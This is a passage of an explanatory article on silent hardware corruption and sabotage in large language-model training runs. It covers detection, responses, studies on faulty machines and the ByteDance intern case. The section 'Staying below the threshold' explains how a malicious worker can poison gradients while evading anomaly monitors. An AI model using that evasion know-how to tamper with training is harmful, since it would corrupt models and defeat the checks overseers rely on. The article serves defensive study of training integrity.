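If the software is deterministic, healthy machines produce the same bits whenever they repeat a step. A different result therefore means that one of the two attempts went wrong. If the fault is intermittent, the second attempt is usually clean, so repeating the step reveals the error and corrects it.

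Repeating a step on bad data gives the same gradient, because the worker computes correctly both times, so the repeat looks like confirmation that nothing is wrong. Repeating the step also fails to reveal a software bug that depends only on the inputs, or natural instability in the model.

A permanent hardware fault can also repeat exactly when a step is rerun. Altenbernd and colleagues expect the rerun to give a different result because the GPU will probably assign the work to different parts of the chip. But some of the settings that make training reproducible also keep that assignment the same. The step has to run on another machine to expose such a fault.

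| Repeat on the same machine | Repeat on another machine | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Different result | Not needed | Intermittent fault |
| Same result | Different result | Permanent fault |
| Same result | Same result | Bad data, a software bug or natural instability |

A malicious worker can behave honestly when asked to repeat its work, but recomputing its original message on a trusted machine would expose a made-up gradient.

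Small differences between two runs don't prove that a step was poisoned unless the software is deterministic. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same gradients in a different order can give a slightly different total. Zheng and colleagues found that changing only the network layout changed the loss. They report that making training deterministic changed the time per step by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%.

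Finding the faulty GPU is harder than repairing the step, because repair needs only one clean attempt, while proving that a particular GPU is defective may require making it fail again. Among the GPUs Zheng and colleagues studied, the share of replays that reproduced an error ranged from one in 100 million to 100%. In one incident, the team restarted training ten times from the same checkpoint. Some runs had no spike, and others spiked at different steps. A bad batch would normally cause a spike at the same step each time, so this pattern suggested a hardware fault.

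The diagnostic system SDCHunter splits the workers into two halves that process identical batches, and compares checksums where data passes between pipeline stages. This slows the replay by 3% and narrows the search to a small group. Training can then continue without that group while engineers look for the defective GPU.

### Choosing a response

The right response depends on when the alarm comes and what caused it.

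| Response | Cost | What it repairs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the step | One step | An intermittent fault caught before the update | Bad data, or a fault that recurs |
| Drop one contribution | One worker's share of the batch | Any bad contribution, if the worker is known | The workers have already averaged |
| Skip the step | One batch | Any bad update not yet applied | The cause lies in the parameters or moments |
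| Rewind to a checkpoint | All steps since the checkpoint | Damage to parameters and moments | The checkpoint is already damaged, or the cause remains |
| Exclude a worker | Its computing power | Future updates | The alarm blamed the wrong worker |

Repeating the step is the best first response to an unexplained alarm, because it loses no data and helps identify the cause. The software must either repeat the step before overwriting the parameters and moments or keep a copy of both.

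If the result is the same and the batch still looks suspicious, the software can drop the worker's contribution or skip the batch. Dropping a contribution keeps the other workers' work. But if the software does this whenever a gradient looks unusual, the model will learn less from honest workers with rare data. Skipping a batch must leave both the parameters and the optimiser's moments unchanged, so the software can't just pass Adam a zero gradient.

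Excluding a worker makes sense after repeated, confirmed errors. It doesn't undo the damage already in the model, so training may also need a rewind. Exclusion can cause little delay or slowdown if the rest of the system keeps running. In the Gemini run, the system could continue without a failed group of chips after tens of seconds, at about 97% of its normal speed. Previously, it had to wait ten minutes or more for replacement machines.

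If only the moments are damaged, resetting them may be cheaper than rewinding, though nobody has shown that this works for hardware faults.

### When the alarm comes late

A checkpoint saved after a poisoned update contains that update's effects. Suppose training saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and a fault corrupts step 10,200. If the team detects the fault at step 10,210, it can return to the checkpoint from step 10,000 and repeat 210 steps. If it detects the fault at step 13,200, the checkpoints from steps 11,000, 12,000 and 13,000 all contain the damage, so it has to repeat 3,200 steps. A team that keeps only its three latest checkpoints would have no clean one left. On average, the number of repeated steps equals the detection delay plus half the interval between checkpoints.

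K2-V2's automatic restart used the latest checkpoint before the alarm:

$$t_{\text{rollback}}=\left\lfloor\frac{t_{\text{spike}}}{I}\right\rfloor\times I,$$

where $I$ is the interval between checkpoints and the brackets mean rounding down. The report describes this as a known-good checkpoint, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. With checkpoints every 1,000 steps, a spike that begins at step 63,990 and triggers the alarm at step 64,040 sends the run back to step 64,000, ten steps after the trouble started. The wide window that prevents false alarms also makes this more likely. A safer rule would start from when the loss first rose and go back at least one checkpoint further if the spike returned.

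Rare faults take the most computing to trace. Zheng and colleagues estimated how much is needed for faults with different chances of visibly changing the loss at each step. At 1%, the fault shows up after about 100 steps, with about one damaged checkpoint. At 0.01%, it takes about 10,000 steps, with ten or more damaged checkpoints. Finding the GPU by replaying the training software would then take almost three times as much computing as the entire training run. *Gemini 2.5* reports that on earlier large runs at Google, finding a faulty machine could take many hours and force the team to repeat many possibly corrupted steps. The newer system identified faulty machines within a few minutes.

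A late alarm doesn't always justify a rewind. In the experiments by Altenbernd and colleagues, an undetected fault set training back 30 to 40 steps, so rewinding 500 steps to undo it would lose more progress than it saved. The K2-V2 team's policy fits this reasoning. They left narrow spikes alone but rewound after wide ones, which they found sometimes harmed performance on later tests. If parameters become NaN or training collapses, a rewind is necessary.

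The timing of a loss spike also matters, because a spike late in a run can ruin the final model. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned language models on faulty machines, models whose loss spiked midway recovered, but one whose loss spiked near the end finished with zero accuracy on the task. Evaluating the final weights before keeping them would catch such a failure.

### Staying below the threshold

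Any usable threshold has to let most honest variation through, and an attacker can stay within that variation. The K2-V2 score excludes anything less than five standard deviations above normal. Suppose a monitor applies the same limit to a worker's messages, and an attacker shifts each message by one standard deviation in the same harmful direction, well under the limit. After 10,000 steps, the shifts add up to 10,000 standard deviations, while independent honest noise typically adds up to only about 100.

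A monitor that averages over time can narrow this gap. Averaging $N$ messages reduces the noise by a factor of $\sqrt N$, so a shift of one standard deviation reaches the five-deviation limit after 25 steps. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations takes 2,500 steps, and one of 0.015 takes about 111,000, which is longer than a run of 100,000 steps. The patient attacker can still push in the same direction throughout the run, but far more weakly. But if honest workers have different data, the limit must also allow for the lasting differences between them, and averaging doesn't reduce that allowance.

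Attackers can also exploit what a detector doesn't measure. In the earlier four-worker example, one worker sent −7 times the gradient and turned the average from $x$ into $-x$. The gradient norm didn't change, so $\Delta G_t$ would be zero and the update-size detector would miss the attack, even though training moved uphill. Comparing the workers' gradient directions before averaging would easily catch it. That comparison would be much less effective against a small sideways push that barely changes each message's length or its agreement with the others.

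## Has this happened in real training runs?

Companies that train the largest models report that faulty hardware has corrupted their runs. There is much less public evidence of sabotage. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern in 2024 for interfering with a research team's training jobs. The intern has since admitted to some interference, but former colleagues describe far more. Many loss spikes have no established cause.

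### Silent errors in Llama 3 and Gemini

During 54 days of pretraining Llama 3, its 2024 family of language models, Meta had six unplanned interruptions that it attributed to silent data corruption. Google estimated that silent data corruption occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. Ma and colleagues cite both figures from the developers' technical reports.

Meta's count averages one incident every nine days. The largest Llama 3 model trained on about 16,000 GPUs. If that many were running throughout, there was one incident per 144,000 GPU-days, or about one every 400 years for a single GPU. At the same rate per GPU, a run on 100,000 GPUs would have one about every 35 hours.

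Meta's figure covers only errors that someone noticed and traced to hardware, so the true number may be higher. Google's is an estimate, although Altenbernd and colleagues describe it as the actual rate of disruptions. Neither figure measures how much damage the errors did to the models.

Data-centre memory typically stores extra bits that let it correct one flipped bit and detect two. As Altenbernd and colleagues explain, this protection can miss three or more flips, and it doesn't cover unprotected communication links or calculation errors. Such errors can come from manufacturing defects or ageing components, and heat and heavy use make them more likely. Radiation can also flip bits, but this is comparatively rare on Earth.

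Later reports describe more cases but rarely give comparable rates. Google's figures for Gemini 2.5 imply about 15 confirmed hardware errors per 100,000 steps. At ByteDance, Wan and colleagues traced three NaN incidents in one month to infrastructure, which can include causes other than silent corruption. Altenbernd and colleagues cite a warning from DeepSeek, rather than a measurement, that silent errors can spread through many training steps and may affect a model's quality. Zheng and colleagues came closest to linking a loss spike in a real run to hardware, when ten restarts from the same checkpoint gave different results.

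Several developers have independently reported silent corruption in large runs, which is strong evidence that it occurs. There is only weak evidence that it has ruined a large model, because the published figures are counts of interruptions and repeated steps.

### Training on machines known to be faulty

To see what real hardware errors do to a model, Ma and colleagues used 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests for silent errors. The tests put the chips and their communication links under heavy load and include a short training run whose results must match precomputed values. The provider can test a machine only when no customer is using it, so a machine that begins to fail during a months-long run can keep corrupting that run. Some of the 15 were healthy at first and failed the tests only after customers had used them for training.

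Ma and colleagues paired each faulty machine with a healthy one and trained the same model on both, with the same data in the same order. They used a compiler that fixed the order of every operation. All 15 healthy machines then gave identical results, so any difference within a pair had to come from the faulty machine.

They isolated the errors at three levels:

- **One operation.** They compared the two machines' results after every attention block and every feed-forward block, the two kinds of block that make up each layer. They then overwrote the faulty machine's values with the correct ones, so that errors couldn't build up from block to block.
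- **One training step.** They let errors travel through a whole forward and backward pass, then compared the gradients. After each update, they copied the healthy machine's parameters to the faulty one, so both started the next step from the same point.
- **A whole run.** They corrected nothing and let the two models drift apart.

In individual operations, three machines produced no errors, while the worst computed 2.9% of its attention outputs incorrectly. The errors came in bursts separated by long stretches of correct results. The two machines with the most errors had their highest error rates in the first few steps, probably because starting a run puts extra load on the system.

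On one machine, the average relative error among the wrong values in a block reached almost 10¹³. The errors may have been less serious than that sounds, because a relative error can be enormous when the correct value is nearly zero. The same machine's gradient was never off by more than 1.7%.

For a single step, Ma and colleagues measured the largest error relative to the correct gradient,

$$\max_t\frac{\lVert g'_t-g_t\rVert}{\lVert g_t\rVert},$$

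where $g'_t$ is the faulty machine's gradient at step $t$ and $g_t$ is the correct one. The median across the 15 machines was 0.8%. Even the highest value, 5.1%, can turn a gradient by only about 3 degrees. Each model also trained entirely on one faulty machine, which made the errors as visible as possible. In a run that averages gradients from 1,000 machines, a 5.1% error on one of them would move the average by about 0.005% of the length of that machine's gradient.

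### Different weights, same loss

In the whole-run test, Ma and colleagues pretrained a model with the same design as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on Wikipedia text for 2,500 steps. The parameters on the faulty machines drifted steadily while the loss looked normal. One machine made no errors until about step 450, and its parameters began to drift soon after.

Most of the models drifted at similar rates, although some machines made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues suggest that an error only triggers the drift, and the shape of the loss surface determines its speed. Once two models have slightly different parameters, they get different gradients, so the gap can keep growing without further errors.

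The researchers conclude that the errors pushed the models towards different local minima. The experiment was too short to show this directly, because none of the models was near the end of training. They had completed only 2,500 steps of a 100,000-step learning-rate schedule, and the first 2,000 were warm-up.

Hardware errors can also change a model's weights without making it less accurate. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B on six multiple-choice tasks on every machine. They counted how often each model's answers differed from those of the model trained on the healthy machine. For comparison, they shuffled the training data differently on a healthy machine. On five tasks, apart from two runs that failed completely, hardware errors changed fewer answers than reshuffling did. On the sixth, ScienceQA, errors on six of the faulty machines changed more answers than reshuffling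 did, up to 21% compared with 15%, but accuracy was still at least as high as on the healthy machine.

Both failures among the 90 fine-tuning runs came from the same machine. Its models scored zero on CosmosQA and RACE, where the healthy machine's models scored 91% and 87%. Random guessing would get some multiple-choice questions right, so these models had presumably stopped producing usable answers. Gradient clipping with a limit of 0.3 didn't prevent the failures.

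Loss spikes depended on the task as well as the machine. Several machines caused them on CosmosQA, but none did on OpenbookQA. The paper lists the machine with the two failures among those whose loss spiked midway through CosmosQA and then recovered, but it also reports a spike near the end for that machine, so its loss may have spiked twice.

Surprisingly, that machine was not among the worst by other measures. The table compares it with four others, using Ma and colleagues' numbering.

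| Machine | Wrong values per billion attention outputs | Largest gradient error | Fine-tuning result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 28,900,000 | 5.1% | Close to normal on all six tasks |
| 10 | 4,780,000 | 1.0% | Close to normal on all six tasks |
| 1 | 15,500 | 3.7% | Close to normal on all six tasks |
| 6 | 1.7 | 0.4% | Zero accuracy on two tasks |
| 12 | 0 | 0.2% | Same answers as the healthy machine on all six tasks |

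Two failures are too few to establish a pattern, and machine 6 may have made more errors during fine-tuning than during pretraining. But a low error rate on one workload doesn't guarantee that a machine is safe to use for another.

The measurements may also understate the problem. One machine rarely made errors when Ma and colleagues compared results after every block, but its gradients were wrong at every step when they compared only once per step. Frequent comparisons leave the chips idle more often, and less heavily used chips seem to make fewer errors. The sample also includes only machines that had failed the provider's tests, and faults that those tests miss may behave differently.

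Ma and colleagues saw no spikes in pretraining, which they suggest may be because the runs were too short or the model too small. Their study is strong evidence that real faults can change a model's weights unnoticed, and it includes two examples of a ruined model. It provides no direct evidence about a large run in which one faulty machine trains alongside thousands of healthy ones.

### The ByteDance intern

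In October 2024, a message about sabotage at a leading technology company spread through groups on the Chinese messaging app WeChat. ByteDance responded that an intern had maliciously interfered with model training and that it had dismissed the intern in August. It denied any effect on its commercial projects, online business or large models (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*). It also called claims of 8,000 affected GPUs and losses of tens of millions of dollars "seriously exaggerated".

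ByteDance gave more details the following month in an internal disciplinary notice. Chen, in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*, relays its contents from a Chinese newspaper. According to the notice, the intern was unhappy with how the team allocated resources and tampered with code to disrupt a research project's training, which wasted significant resources. The company sued for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and a public apology. ByteDance declined to comment on the lawsuit when Mo and Goh of Reuters asked about it.

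Other details came only from the press. Wu, in TechNode, summarises a report by the Chinese outlet Jiemian that the intern used a vulnerability in Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, to put destructive code into the team's shared models. Training then reportedly became unstable and gave poor results, and engineers couldn't find the cause. ByteDance's public statement confirmed the interference but not this account of how it worked.

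In 2024, an unnamed source inside the company told the newspaper cited by Chen that the intern had repeatedly denied any wrongdoing. In a podcast interview in October 2026, the former intern admitted interfering with another intern's programs and claimed never to have denied it. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix Tech) compared the interview with a document circulated by former colleagues, who described a much longer campaign.

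| | ByteDance, 2024 | Former intern, 2026 | Former colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Code tampering that disrupted training | Programs that made jobs hang or stop | Altered data-loading code, and files that dealt with data sampling and gradients |
| How long | During the summer | About five times in ten days | Four months |
| What it affected | One research project | One person's experiments | LlamaGen, a research project on up to 100 GPUs, then Goku, a larger video-generation project |

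The former intern also disputes the motive in ByteDance's notice, and blames the other intern's treatment of colleagues.

The difference between the accounts matters because a job can be stopped without being poisoned. If one worker hangs during an all-reduce, the others wait and the run halts, but no wrong numbers enter the model. Changing which examples a worker receives, or what happens to its gradients, could produce poisoned updates while the run continues. The case clearly involved deliberate disruption of training, but whether it involved poisoned updates depends largely on whether the colleagues' account is accurate.

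Three people signed that account. Phoenix Tech checked their identities, partly through their GitHub pages, and found that two were joint first authors of the Goku project. This makes the document likely to be genuine but doesn't verify its technical claims. Neither ByteDance nor the former intern had responded to the new allegations when the article appeared.

If the colleagues are right, the case shows how hard it is to recognise sabotage from its symptoms. They describe months of checking logs, rerunning jobs and trying to reproduce failures on different machines. The problems came and went, so a successful run after a change didn't prove that the change had fixed anything. They say the intern took part in the debugging discussions. On 30 July 2024, a team member happened to notice modified data-loading code on one machine. Login records showed that only the machine's owner and the intern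 had used it, and the next day the team found more suspicious code in the intern's directory.

The court's first ruling ordered the former intern to pay 500,000 yuan, about $70,000, for breach of contract. It rejected the claim for 8 million yuan and the demand for an apology. ByteDance appealed, and Phoenix Tech described the appeal as still pending on 13 October 2026. The former intern accepts the award as fair. The ruling, as reported, doesn't establish how long the interference lasted or what it did to the models.

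In a separate criminal case in Beijing, an engineer halted another department's training by deleting 89 terabytes of its files, including training data and models. The Hong Kong outlet 星岛头条 (Sing Tao Headline), in *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), reports that maintenance staff noticed after 17 hours. Unlike subtler sabotage, the deletion could be recognised without interpreting a loss curve. The court sentenced the engineer to five years and ten months in prison, and a higher court upheld the sentence.

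### Spikes that nobody has traced

Most publicly described cases of training instability involve neither a confirmed hardware fault nor an accusation of sabotage. PaLM's loss spikes are the best-known example. Restarting and skipping data got past them, but this would also have worked if an intermittent hardware fault had caused them, so it doesn't show what the cause was.

K2-Horizon's spike is easier to interpret. It returned at the same point more than forty times, which a random fault would be very unlikely to do, but a permanent fault or a software bug could have caused it.

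There is very good evidence that real training runs become unstable, but the evidence for any particular cause is often poor. Unexplained spikes are not good evidence of hidden faults or attacks, since they also occur in small models during ordinary experiments.

### Has an outsider derailed a large run?

No outsider derailed INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B or the earlier 1.2-billion-parameter run with Gauntlet, as far as their organisers have disclosed. These are among the best-documented large runs over the internet, and an outsider could have derailed a run at a project that published less. INTELLECT-1 also accepted only approved providers, so it is weak evidence of what strangers would do.

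With so few runs, the lack of a known case is weak evidence that attacks are rare. Suppose outsiders seriously disrupted 30% of open runs, and organisers recognised and published one such attack in five. The chance of hearing about no attack in three runs would then be

$$(1-0.3\times0.2)^3\approx83\%.$$

If attacks never happened, the chance would be 100%. Silence from three runs therefore barely distinguishes between the two possibilities.

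The assumed reporting rate is a guess, but there are good reasons to expect it to be low. Companies have little incentive to publicise sabotage. ByteDance made its public statement about two months after dismissing the intern, and only once rumours had spread. Organisers may also fail to recognise an attack, because a brief poisoned interval can look like an ordinary loss spike, and they have little reason to investigate if a restart fixes the problem.

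Screening adds another complication, because a system that rejects a malicious contribution prevents the damage that would have made the attempt newsworthy.
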